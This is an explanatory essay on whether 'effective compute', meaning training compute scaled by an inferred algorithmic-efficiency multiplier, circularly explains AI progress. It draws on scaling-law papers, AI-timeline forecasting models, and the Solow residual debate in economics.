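# Is effective compute a circular explanation of AI progress?

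## What effective compute is and how forecasts use it

Effective compute measures how much computation went into training an AI model, adjusted for the quality of the training methods. Researchers multiply the number of arithmetic operations in the training run by a factor for better algorithms, so a method twice as efficient as an older one gives twice the effective compute for the same number of operations. Many forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone use this quantity. Forecasters project its growth, estimate how much the milestone needs, and find the year in which the projection reaches that amount.

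The dispute is about the factor for algorithms. Researchers usually infer it from how well models perform, and critics object that a quantity inferred from performance cannot explain performance.

### Training compute, prediction loss and scaling laws

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text, checks how well it predicted each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Training compute, T, is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For transformers, the network design behind most current language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four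 to work out the corrections. By that rule, one pass over 23 billion tokens with 1.5 billion parameters, the upper end of the paper's experiments, takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly half a million times as much.

The usual score for such a model during training is its prediction loss, or cross-entropy. This is the average, over a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.3, and a probability of one gives zero, so lower is better.

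A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives performance as a function of training compute for one method. Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers of different sizes and found that loss fell as a power of compute, over eight orders of magnitude:

L = (T₀ / T)^0.05

where T₀ is a constant that depends on the test text and on how the text divides into tokens. The exponent is tiny. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4 per cent, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million. This has an awkward consequence for everything that follows. Because large changes in compute buy small changes in loss, a small improvement in loss from a cleverer method looks like a large amount of compute.

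The curve is an empirical pattern, not a law of nature. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and presents the formula as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental regimes. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law. The curve also describes a particular way of training. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues revised it with a better way of dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data, and that revision was itself an algorithmic improvement.

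### Compute saved at equal performance

Counting operations is easier than measuring the quality of an algorithm. For a task like sorting a list, computer scientists can measure how the number of steps grows with the length of the list. This method does not work for recognising photographs, because the solutions are approximate and the problem's difficulty has no numerical measure. Researchers instead reported progress as records in image accuracy, translation scores and Go ratings, which cannot be converted into one another.

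Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, got around this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by holding performance constant. They fixed it at the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 per cent of the time. Hernandez and Brown took public re-implementations of later networks, trained most of them from scratch, and counted the operations each needed to match that figure. AlexNet took 90 passes through the images, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 and used about half as many operations per pass. Together, these savings meant the later network needed 44 times less compute, which is a doubling of efficiency every 16 months over seven years. Hardware would have improved elevenfold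 in that time if chips had followed the original Moore's law.

The factor of 44 is a measurement, but it depends partly on judgment. AlexNet had almost finished learning after 62 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have made the factor 30. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls the size of each parameter update, the measured efficiency of newer networks often rose two- to fourfold, though their final accuracy barely changed. The factor also varies by task. In English-to-French translation, a transformer needed 61 times less compute than a system from three years earlier.

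The compute used in the largest AI experiments grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute", the variable that forecasters now use. By this they meant the compute that someone would have needed to reach 2018 capabilities by only scaling up 2012 methods. They said this part of the paper was more speculative than the rest. Their caution was reasonable because they measured the 25-fold gain at a level of accuracy that the old method had reached, then applied it to systems like AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from scratch and whose capabilities nobody had come near with 2012 methods.

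Hernandez and Brown thought that a factor of 25 was probably too low for such systems. They suggested that scaling up an early game-playing network until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo used, or even more. Since nobody was going to run that experiment, they proposed extrapolating the old method's scaling law beyond the data to estimate the compute required.

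In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, later separated two questions: how much less compute 2024 algorithms need to match 2020 performance, and how much more compute 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 performance. People often treat the two answers as the same number, but they may differ. A laboratory can answer the first question with a modest training run, while the second may require a run larger than anyone can afford.

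### The multiplier and the doubled budget

The efficiency multiplier, A, is how many times less training compute a newer method needs than a reference method to reach the same performance. Effective compute is the product:

E = A × T

Suppose the reference method reaches a loss of 2.00 with 10²⁴ FLOP, and a new method reaches the same loss with half as much, so A = 2. A developer who switches to the new method and keeps the budget of 10²⁴ has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴, and should expect the loss the reference method would reach on twice the budget. With Kaplan's exponent, that is about 1.93. If the developer also doubles the real budget, E becomes 4 × 10²⁴, because the gains from better methods and bigger budgets multiply.

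Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), plots capability against training compute on a logarithmic axis, where a better method shifts the whole line to the left by the factor A. Ho calls this picture oversimplified because it assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, so that one factor applies at every scale. He also prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress", because much of the reduction in compute may come from better training data.

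Any figure for E has to come with its reference algorithm and its yardstick. The reference algorithm has A = 1 by construction, so 10²⁶ effective FLOP in units of a 2020 method is a different quantity from 10²⁶ in units of a 2023 method. The yardstick is the performance measure used to judge two methods equal. Loss was the natural choice for years, but it misses much of what developers now do after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers, so recent work often uses broader yardsticks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, estimated from many benchmarks together; Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. Cunningham, Althoff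 and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these the two common metrics of AI capability and add that both have flaws.

### From a multiplier to a date

A forecast needs several more ingredients. A model that Epoch AI published in 2023 lays them out cleanly. Its target was "transformative AI", meaning AI whose wide deployment would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The steps run in this order:

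1. Project the spending on the largest training run. Epoch started from an estimated $61 million in 2023 and let the figure grow until it approached a ceiling, a small share of gross world product.
2. Project the price of hardware. Over its working life a $5,000 chip gave roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2023, and the number rises as chips improve.
3. Multiply the two to get training compute. For 2023 this comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
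4. Multiply again, by the efficiency multiplier. Epoch took the historical rate in image recognition, about 2.5-fold a year, adjusted it by a guess (from an internal poll) at how far progress towards transformative AI would differ, and capped the total possible gain.
5. Estimate the effective compute that the milestone needs. The lower a model's loss, the more of its writing an expert judge must read before telling it from a human's. Epoch asked what loss would let a model keep this up for about the length of a scientific manuscript, and used a scaling law to turn that loss into FLOP at 2023 efficiency.
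6. Find the year in which effective compute first exceeds the requirement.

Because almost every input is uncertain, Epoch drew the inputs at random many times and reported the share of draws in which the lines had crossed by each year. The median crossing year under the default settings was 2029.

The multiplier A can change the forecast date a lot. In a made-up example, the largest run today uses 10²⁵ FLOP, the milestone needs 10²⁸ FLOP at today's efficiency, and training compute grows fourfold a year. With no progress in algorithms, training compute reaches 10²⁸ FLOP in about five years. If A also grows 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows tenfold a year and reaches 10²⁸ FLOP in three years.

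Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent training compute. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch's GATE kept this conversion but let AI systems take over research tasks, so A grows faster as AI improves. Other forecasts have dropped the fixed compute requirement. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the algorithmic multiplier to scale training compute into effective compute, and forecasts METR's time horizon instead of a single threshold.

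### The charge of circularity

Someone with access to the hardware logs could count training compute, one of the two factors in E, without testing the model. No comparable record exists for the other factor, the multiplier, at the frontier. Instead, a researcher observes that a new model performs better than the old method would have with the same training compute, and attributes the excess to algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the usual procedure, since algorithmic progress is "usually not directly observable".

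The strongest form of the charge is that this makes the theory true whatever happens. If two models use the same training compute and one scores far higher, its algorithms must have been better. If a model uses ten times the compute and scores no higher, its algorithms must have been ten times worse. Some value of A will fit any score at any budget, so the claim that capability follows effective compute rules nothing out. Forecasts have the same problem. If the milestone arrives early, algorithms improved faster than expected. If it arrives late, they improved more slowly, or the requirement was higher than anyone thought. In either case, the forecaster changes an estimate and keeps the model. On this view, a compute-based forecast is an extrapolation of past capability that looks like engineering because it is expressed in FLOP.

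Hernandez and Brown ran newer methods and counted the compute each needed to match AlexNet. Critics can still call forecasts circular, because forecasts are about frontier models, where nobody runs the old method and the multiplier comes from an extrapolated curve or from the scores themselves.

Effective compute is also used outside forecasting. Thomas Larsen, writing on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, complained that early safety policies at the leading labs invoked it without defining it precisely. OpenAI's policy called for dangerous-capability evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, but didn't define the term. Anthropic's did define it, and tracked it through capabilities such as loss on a test set. A trigger like Anthropic's is odd because the developer must measure capability to find out whether it is time to measure capability. Larsen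 recommended dropping the conversion to effective compute and basing the trigger on the score of a cheap benchmark. Legislators have mostly used raw compute. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the EU AI Act sets requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Raw compute is hard to dispute, but it doesn't account for better algorithms.

Estimates of whether AI could speed up its own development also rely on effective compute. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI systems take over AI research, AI software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reaches its limits. They equate this to 6 to 16 years' worth of AI progress because effective compute has recently risen about tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that capability depends only on the product A × T,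 so that one per cent more efficiency has the same effect as one per cent more compute. They calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each extra ECI point raised research effort by 15 per cent, and their rough estimate for recent years is 9 per cent. They acknowledge the assumption, and both sets of results would change if the efficiency multiplier turned out to mean something else.

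The most important case for forecasting a date is the one in which spending on chips levels off. If training compute stays fixed, the hypothetical milestone, a thousandfold away in effective compute, would be reached in about seven and a half years with A growing 2.5-fold a year, or in ten years with A only doubling each year. It may never be reached if past gains in A came from methods that help only as training runs get bigger.

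## Where the definition is circular and where it is not

The charge of circularity is correct for any single model, as a few lines of algebra show. It is weaker once a forecaster commits to a rule for how the multiplier varies across models, because a score can then contradict the rule.

### A multiplier for every score

Suppose researchers have trained the reference algorithm at many sizes and drawn its scaling law, C = g(T), where C is a capability score and g always rises. They can read such a curve backwards as well as forwards. Starting from a score, they find the training compute at which the reference reaches it, written g⁻¹(C). Now a laboratory trains a model by some newer method, spends T₁ operations and gets a score of C₁. The model's effective compute is whatever the reference would have needed for that score, and the multiplier is that amount divided by the real one:

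E₁ = g⁻¹(C₁)

A₁ = E₁ / T₁

The model's effective compute, E₁ = g⁻¹(C₁), is calculated from its score, C₁, using the reference curve g. Putting E₁ back into the curve to predict the score gives g(g⁻¹(C₁)), which is C₁ whatever the score was. So the statement that this model's capability follows its effective compute is true before anyone has tested the model. E₁ is the score in other units, like a Celsius reading converted to Fahrenheit.

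An invented curve makes this concrete. Let the reference score C = 10·log₁₀(T) − 100, so that every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP scores 150. A laboratory spends 10²⁵ FLOP on a new method and gets one of these scores:

| Score of the new model | Compute the reference would need | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 |
| 170 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 100 |
| 130 | 10²³ FLOP | 0.01 |

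The model in the last row scored 20 points lower than the old method would have on the same budget. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a multiplier of 0.01 just means that the laboratory picked a bad method. No other score could contradict it either.

With real models the same arithmetic can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 reached similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, this is a fivefold gain in a month, or about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that estimates algorithmic progress from the capabilities of existing models, gives this example as a warning about its own method. The division is correct, but the definition doesn't separate a better algorithm from a difference between two companies, and an error in the estimate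 of either company's compute would also go into the multiplier.

Larsen, who objected to effective compute in safety policies, pointed out that a developer could make a model do badly on the chosen benchmark and then claim that its effective compute had not grown, even if the model was clearly more capable overall.

### One growth rate for all models

Now add a rule to the invented example: A is 1 today and grows tenfold a year. After t years the multiplier is 10ᵗ, and the score of any model has to be

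C = 10·log₁₀(T) + 10t − 100

The rule predicts that a model trained a year from now on 10²⁶ FLOP will score 170. If it scores 163, the multiplier A that fits is 2, not the 10 the rule required, so the rule is wrong. The definition of effective compute is the same in both versions, but A now comes from somewhere other than the score it is used to explain.

The fewer free parameters an effective compute model has, the more ways the data can contradict it. Suppose there are twenty models with one score each, and the reference curve has already been measured. If each model has its own multiplier, there are twenty adjustable numbers for twenty observations, so the fit is perfect for any data. If all the models share one starting level and one growth rate, there are only two adjustable numbers, which leaves eighteen degrees of freedom. Estimating the slope of the reference curve from the same twenty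 models reduces that to seventeen. Giving each of five laboratories its own level of algorithmic skill is more realistic, but it uses four more, leaving thirteen.

This count can make a theory look better supported than it is. If compute and calendar time rise almost in step, even twenty models can provide very little evidence about which of them raised the scores. The rule also needs a stated margin of error. A forecaster who says "tenfold a year, give or take a factor of ten for any one model" has allowed every score from 160 to 180 in the example above, so a score of 163 no longer counts against the forecast.

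### Three complaints under one word

Critics use "circular" for three complaints, and each can be true without the others.

One complaint is that the definition is circular, and the algebra above supports it. The circularity does little harm by itself. Economists define the productivity residual in the same way, as the part of economic growth left over after they have counted labour and capital. The harm starts when somebody uses the identity as an explanation, saying that a model is better because its effective compute is higher, when the only evidence of higher effective compute is that the model is better. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* defines "software" in a related way. It counts running twice as many copies of an AI system on the same hardware as a doubling of software, along with any improvement in capability that speeds up AI progress by as much as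 twice the copies would. This definition makes it partly true by stipulation that better software speeds up AI progress. The paper calls the conversion from capability to copies speculative, and repeats its estimate of the returns to research using only the efficiency of running the systems, which gives a lower figure.

Another complaint is that researchers fit and test on the same data. They pick the growth rate that best matches the models of 2019 to 2025, then show that the resulting curve passes through those same models. This can happen even with a good definition and independently measured multipliers, because a researcher could still try several performance measures and starting years and publish the combination that gives the straightest line. The remedy is to estimate the growth rate without some of the models, then check how accurately it predicts them.

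The third complaint is that the forecasts are unfalsifiable, because a forecaster who misses can raise the compute requirement and move the date. Each forecast can be refuted, but the series as a whole cannot be unless the forecaster said in advance how many misses would refute the model. Forecasts based on raw compute have the same problem, because a forecaster can also raise a requirement measured in raw FLOP.

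The circular definition makes a single forecast easier to refute than critics suggest. Because E is the score in other units, a forecast that effective compute will reach 10²⁸ in three years means, on the invented curve, that some model will score 180 by then, and it fails if none does. The critics' stronger objection is that a trend line through past scores would have given the same forecast.

Splitting effective compute into A and T adds a claim about what happens when the two stop growing together. Suppose training compute has grown fourfold a year and A 2.5-fold, and scores have risen ten points a year. Extrapolating the scores alone predicts another ten points next year, whatever happens to training compute, while the split predicts only four if training compute stays flat. As long as both factors keep growing at their old rates, the two forecasts agree, so past scores can't be used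 to choose between them.

### Restrictions that observations could contradict

The empirical content of effective compute comes from assumptions that forecasters add to the definition, sometimes without stating them. The main assumptions follow, each with the kind of observation that would count against it.

- The multiplier is the same at every scale. A method that halves the compute needed at 10²² FLOP also halves it at 10²⁶. Researchers can contradict this by training both methods at two different sizes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, drop the assumption from the start. They define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(T): training the new method with T / f(T) matches training the old one with T. A single multiplier is then the value of this function at one point, and their experiments found that it grows with compute for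 some innovations.

- The multiplier is the same on every task. If A = 10 according to prediction loss, the model should also do as well at coding and mathematics as a reference model trained on ten times the compute. Larsen gives a simple counterexample. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers does not improve its perplexity, which is the prediction loss in another form, but does improve its performance on downstream tasks. So A is 1 by one yardstick and more than 1 by another.

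- Gains multiply together. A technique that saves a factor of two and one that saves a factor of three should save a factor of six in combination. Anyone who adds up separate innovations to get a growth rate needs this, and when Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements they got 7.9 where multiplication had promised 21.7.

- The multiplier grows smoothly, or grows with the resources that go into research. Smooth growth was the rule in the invented example. The research-driven version is stricter, because it ties A to something that people can count separately.

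- Someone measures the multiplier before making the forecast. Suppose small runs show that a new method on 10²² FLOP matches the reference on 3 × 10²² FLOP, so A = 3. Before the big run of 10²⁵ FLOP begins, the researcher announces that it will score about 155. The score has played no part in the prediction, so there is no circle left.

Research-driven growth is the basis of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Its first equation makes METR's time horizon a function of A × T and requires only that the function be differentiable. With a free multiplier for every model, that equation would fit any data. The content is in the second equation, which comes from the economics of innovation:

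dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · X^λ

Here X is the compute that goes into experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The larger β is, the harder further gains become as A rises. If X grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, so a slowdown in the growth of experimental compute must later slow the growth of A. That prediction could turn out to be false. Cunningham and colleagues begin with the same kind of equation but replace experimental compute with research labour, so their version predicts that a slowdown in research labour would slow A instead.

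A prediction from an advance measurement tests several assumptions at once. If a run predicted to score 155 scores 165, the gain may have grown with scale, or the small runs may have used a metric that does not carry over to the final test. The miss shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. Forecasters also need different assumptions. Someone who expects compute to keep growing at its old rate needs only to assume smooth growth in A, while someone asking what happens when compute stalls needs to know whether the old gains depended on scale.

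Even the step from effective compute to capability involves an assumption of this sort. The software explosion estimates assume that doubling effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in the past. The paper lists reasons why this could be too aggressive (good training data may start to require a lot of compute) or too conservative (researchers may find methods that scale better).

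### Up the curve and down it

In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Ho separates two comparisons, one down to an old result and one up to a new one. They can differ by a large factor, which depends on the slopes of the two curves.

The new method keeps the invented curve C = 10·log₁₀(T) − 100, and the old method now has a flatter one, C = 5·log₁₀(T). At 10²⁵ FLOP the new method scores 150 and the old one 125. The new method needs only about 3 × 10²² FLOP to score 125, which is a saving of a factor of about 300. The old method needs 10³⁰ FLOP to score 150, which is 100,000 times more. The factors differ, even with no measurement error, because the same 25-point gap is divided by different slopes. Dividing by the new method's ten points per power of ten gives 2.5 powers of ten, while dividing by the old method's five points gives five. The two factors agree only when the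 curves are parallel, which amounts to assuming the same multiplier at every scale.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also measures progress in two ways, by how much the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen and by how much capability has risen among models within a factor of √2 of a fixed compute level. The second is the vertical gap. Measuring it doesn't require a multiplier, and it becomes one only when divided by a slope.

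With unequal slopes, the choice of reference can also make progress appear where there was none. Suppose that nobody invents anything and the compute budget for the new method grows tenfold a year, from 10²² to 10²³ to 10²⁴. The multiplier rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 if the old method is the reference, but stays at 1 if the new method is. Gundlach and colleagues likewise conclude from their own results that a rate of progress can be exponential relative to one baseline algorithm and zero relative to another.

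Forecasts mostly need the upward factor, because they estimate how far beyond today's models a given budget will reach. The easier measurements are of the downward factor, which is how much less compute newer methods need to match an older model. For example, Cunningham and colleagues offer the training time needed to match the prediction loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, as a simple measure of A. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. This measurement is not circular, but it does not show how much compute the methods of 2019 would need to match a leading model of 2026.

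The software explosion paper's estimate of 6 to 16 powers of ten of possible improvement is an upward range, meaning more capability for the same compute. A footnote adds that the downward range, meaning the same capability for less compute, could be much smaller, since nobody could train a human-level general AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network. The paper also acknowledges that gains of this size would far exceed known historical examples, such as a hundredfold saving over three years in matching GPT-2.

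Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, has a large downward factor but may have no upward one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, for about 3 per cent of the compute, a thirty- to fortyfold reduction. But Ho points out in his essay for Epoch AI that a developer who has never trained anything larger than 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to get beyond what 10²⁵ FLOP already gives. The large model has to be trained first, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute this takes. So although the fortyfold reduction is a real measurement, it would be a mistake to multiply the compute of the next big training run by forty.

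For most leading models, the upward factor refers to a training run that nobody has carried out. Ho gives the example of GPT-4 scaled up tenfold with the techniques of its time. We can't tell from data on existing models how good it would have been. In the invented example, suppose that researchers have tested the reference only up to 10²⁵ FLOP, where it scores 150, and that a new model scores 170 on the same budget. With the same score and hardware logs, the multiplier is 100 if the reference would keep gaining ten points per tenfold increase in compute, 10,000 if its gains would drop to five points, and 10 if they would rise to twenty.

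A multiplier of this kind is defined by the result of an experiment that someone could run, so it has a definite value even if no one runs it. Forecasters usually have only an extrapolated guess at that value.

### When no amount of old-method compute would do

The old curve may also level off. Suppose the reference scores 150 at 10²⁵ FLOP and approaches a ceiling of 160, closing half of the remaining gap with each tenfold increase in compute. A new model that scores 159 on 10²⁵ FLOP has a multiplier of about 2,100. One that scores 159.9, less than a point higher, has a multiplier of about 4.4 million. If the new model scores 160 or above, the reference cannot match it with any amount of compute, so the multiplier is undefined.

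Larsen raised this concern about LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers displaced. If the LSTM curve flattened on next-token prediction, switching to transformers at a very large scale could count as a millionfold gain in effective compute even if the difference in capability were small.

The same problem came up in the comments under the software explosion paper on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. The paper claimed that AI progress, averaged over a year, would not go thirty times faster without a major paradigm shift, which it described as one that brings massive progress without much growth in effective compute. This confused a commenter, who wrote that if capabilities have gone up, then effective compute has gone up "by definition", since one estimates it by asking how much compute the old paradigm would need for the same performance. To resolve this, the commenter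 suggested that perhaps the old paradigm would need infinite compute.

The reply written on the post's behalf described a new paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A tenfold efficiency gain within that paradigm is a little over three doublings, so it raises effective compute tenfold in the new paradigm's units but about ten-billion-fold in today's.

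Both are right because they use different reference algorithms. The commenter's "by definition" is the identity g(g⁻¹(C)) = C, where g is the old curve, and the reply uses a different curve. The choice of reference algorithm matters for forecasts that state a requirement in a particular year's units, as Epoch AI's 2023 model did. If 2023 methods level off below the milestone, the requirement in 2023 units is infinite and the forecast is that the milestone will never be reached, even if a later method could reach it with an ordinary budget.

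### Counting the work instead of the result

A definition of compute that does not depend on scores would avoid circularity entirely. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) proposes interpreting compute in scaling laws as "logical compute", the work that a plain version of the model would do in training, with every parameter active for every token and one number format throughout. An engineer can calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of data, using the usual six operations per parameter per token.

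Real systems do less physical work than the plain reference version, for example by storing numbers in fewer bits or sending each token through only part of the network. Lu puts these savings into a separate efficiency term, measured in logical FLOP per joule. Lu fixes the reference version because otherwise every engineering gain risks "being absorbed into a redefinition of compute itself".

The definition is independent of the loss when a saving comes from doing the same logical operations with less energy. Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹³ tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ logical FLOP. If the developer switches to a more compact number format and uses half the energy, logical compute stays the same and the efficiency term doubles. The loss should not change, and if it gets worse, the claim that loss follows logical compute has failed a test.

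Many of the disputed gains are different, though. Suppose a team cleans up its training data and reaches the same loss with half the tokens. The usual multiplier would be 2. Logical compute falls to 3 × 10²⁴ and FLOP per joule stays the same, so Lu's efficiency term does not capture the gain, and the scaling law wrongly predicts a higher loss. The same goes for a better optimiser or a better split of the budget between model size and data. Logical compute is a sound measure of something narrower than A, so it cannot replace A.

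Lu does not separate savings in logical compute from gains in logical FLOP per joule. To show how fast efficiency might grow, the paper takes the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown found in image recognition and treats it as 0.75 doublings a year of logical FLOP per joule. But much of that gain came from networks that needed far fewer passes through the images, which reduces the logical compute needed for a given accuracy without increasing the logical FLOP per joule. Hernandez and Brown could measure this saving only by holding accuracy fixed, so using their number makes the definition depend on performance again.

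## How economics, psychology and physics handled the same problem

Researchers in other fields have also had to measure things they could observe only through their effects. Economists infer productivity from growth, psychologists once identified rewards by the behaviour they strengthened, and the first makers of thermometers had no temperature scale to check them against. All of them faced some version of the circularity objection, and their answers help distinguish harmless circularity from the kind that leaves an explanation empty.

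### Economics: measure the inputs without looking at the output

In the 1950s, economists found that having more workers and machines explained surprisingly little of economic growth. Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, calculated that American output per head roughly quadrupled between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53, while hours worked per head fell slightly and capital per head tripled. When he weighted the two inputs by the incomes that labour and property earned in the 1920s, they rose only 14 per cent per head combined, so output per unit of input must have risen about 250 per cent. With the weights of the 1870s, inputs rose 44 per cent and productivity 175 per cent, which still leaves most of the growth unexplained. Since economists knew little about why productivity rises, Abramovitz called the share of growth that came from productivity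 "some sort of measure of our ignorance".

A year later Robert Solow derived a formula for the leftover. He wrote output as Q = A × F(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is a term that shifts the whole function up or down. Output growth then equals the growth of A plus the growth of each input multiplied by its elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one per cent. Nobody can observe these elasticities directly. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, explains that Solow assumed firms pay for each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, in which case its elasticity equals its share of total income, which national accounts record.

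In a made-up economy, output grows 3 per cent a year, capital 4 per cent and hours of work 1 per cent. A quarter of income goes to the owners of capital and three quarters to workers. Capital therefore accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and labour for 0.75. The remaining 1.25 points are the Solow residual, also called total factor productivity. Solow applied this method to American data for 1909 to 1949 and attributed about seven eighths of the growth in output per hour to the residual.

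Cunningham and colleagues write that the conventional model of AI progress is C = A × T, and that researchers calculate A as C / T, "just as TFP is estimated by the Solow residual". This estimate has the same weaknesses as the economists' residual, which according to Hulten contains measurement error, omitted inputs and mistakes in the model as well as innovation. Solow also assumed that innovation raises output by the same proportion at every combination of capital and labour, just as the AI model assumes that the multiplier A is the same at every scale.

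When that assumption is false, more training compute can look like better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, in which a developer can only use as much algorithmic quality as the training compute allows. As long as A is larger than T, capability grows with the square of training compute, so doubling training compute doubles C / T even though the algorithms haven't changed.

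One response to a large residual is to measure the inputs better. In *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) proposed that almost no residual would be left if economists measured output and inputs accurately. They started with conventional figures for the American private economy from 1945 to 1965 and corrected one kind of error after another. Each row below includes the corrections above it.

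| Correction | Residual, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.60 |
| Adding up different goods and services properly | 1.49 |
| Prices of buildings and equipment | 1.41 |
| How intensively people and machines worked | 0.96 |
| Weighting each kind of capital by its rental price | 0.58 |
| Weighting workers by their schooling | 0.10 |

After all the corrections, inputs explained 96.7 per cent of growth, up from 52.4 per cent. The evidence for the corrections came from outside the growth figures. To estimate how hard machines worked, for example, they compared the electricity that factory motors used with what the motors could have used. The ratio was 21.6 per cent in 1954 and 24.0 per cent in 1962. They then had to assume that buildings and equipment outside factories followed the same trend, which is a large assumption to base on data about factory motors. The result also depended on the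 starting year. A calculation starting in 1953 left growth of 0.72 per cent a year unexplained.

The economist Edward Denison disputed Jorgenson and Griliches's claim that the residual was negligible. According to *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* (2021), a short history from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, the two sides moved closer over the next five years, and Jorgenson and Griliches revised their study to credit productivity with a much larger part of growth. Their original claim was therefore a real hypothesis, because better measurement could count against it and eventually did.

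Denison had read Jorgenson and Griliches as counting any increase in what a worker or machine produces as an increase in the quantity of labour or capital. They replied in a footnote that an index built that way would show no productivity growth by definition, because it adds each input's price growth to its quantity growth. In the made-up economy, suppose that wages rise 2 per cent a year and the return on capital falls 1 per cent. Measured labour then grows 1 + 2 = 3 per cent and measured capital 4 − 1 = 3 per cent, so the inputs together grow 3 per cent, the same as output, and measured productivity growth is zero.

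Effective compute for a single model has the same structure as this rejected index, because it counts every gain from better methods as more of the input. A residual is harmless if researchers measure the inputs independently of the output, but empty if they adjust an input until it accounts for the output. In AI, researchers can measure research staff and experimental compute independently of the output.

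### The identity critique and its limits

Some economists think Solow's method is circular at a deeper level. National accounts are built so that the value of output equals the income of workers plus the income of owners:

Q = wL + rK

Here w is the wage and r is the return on capital. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any technology. If an economist converts it into growth rates and subtracts the growth of capital and labour, as Solow did, the remainder is the average growth of w and r, weighted by income shares. In the made-up economy this is three quarters of 2 per cent minus a quarter of 1 per cent, or 1.25 per cent, which is equal to the residual. Jorgenson and Griliches found the equality convenient because it lets economists calculate productivity from either quantities or prices.

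In *Laws of Production and Laws of Algebra: The Humbug Production Function* (1974), Anwar Shaikh argued that data can fit the Cobb-Douglas function, the standard formula for how output depends on capital and labour, even if the economy doesn't have that technology. When income shares stay constant, the accounting identity can be rearranged into this function, Q = A × K^0.25 × L^0.75, with A made up of wages and returns. The accounts therefore guarantee a good fit. As a demonstration, Shaikh invented an economy whose data points spelled HUMBUG on a graph of output per worker against capital per worker. Solow's procedure still gave a nearly perfect Cobb-Douglas fit.

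Solow replied that his 1957 calculation had assumed a production function, not tested one. He argued that people who say such functions work mean that the functions fit data on inputs and output without using income shares, and that the fitted curve then roughly matches actual wages and returns. When he fitted the HUMBUG data directly, with a steady time trend in place of the year-by-year residual, capital had no measurable effect.

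Jesus Felipe and John McCombie, who have since developed the critique, answer that Solow's test failed only because a steady trend poorly approximates how wages and returns actually move. With a more flexible trend, the good fit comes back. They have also simulated firms whose technology they chose, and found that regressions on the money value of output produced the income shares instead of the true coefficients. I find the simulations the most persuasive part of their case because the right answer was known.

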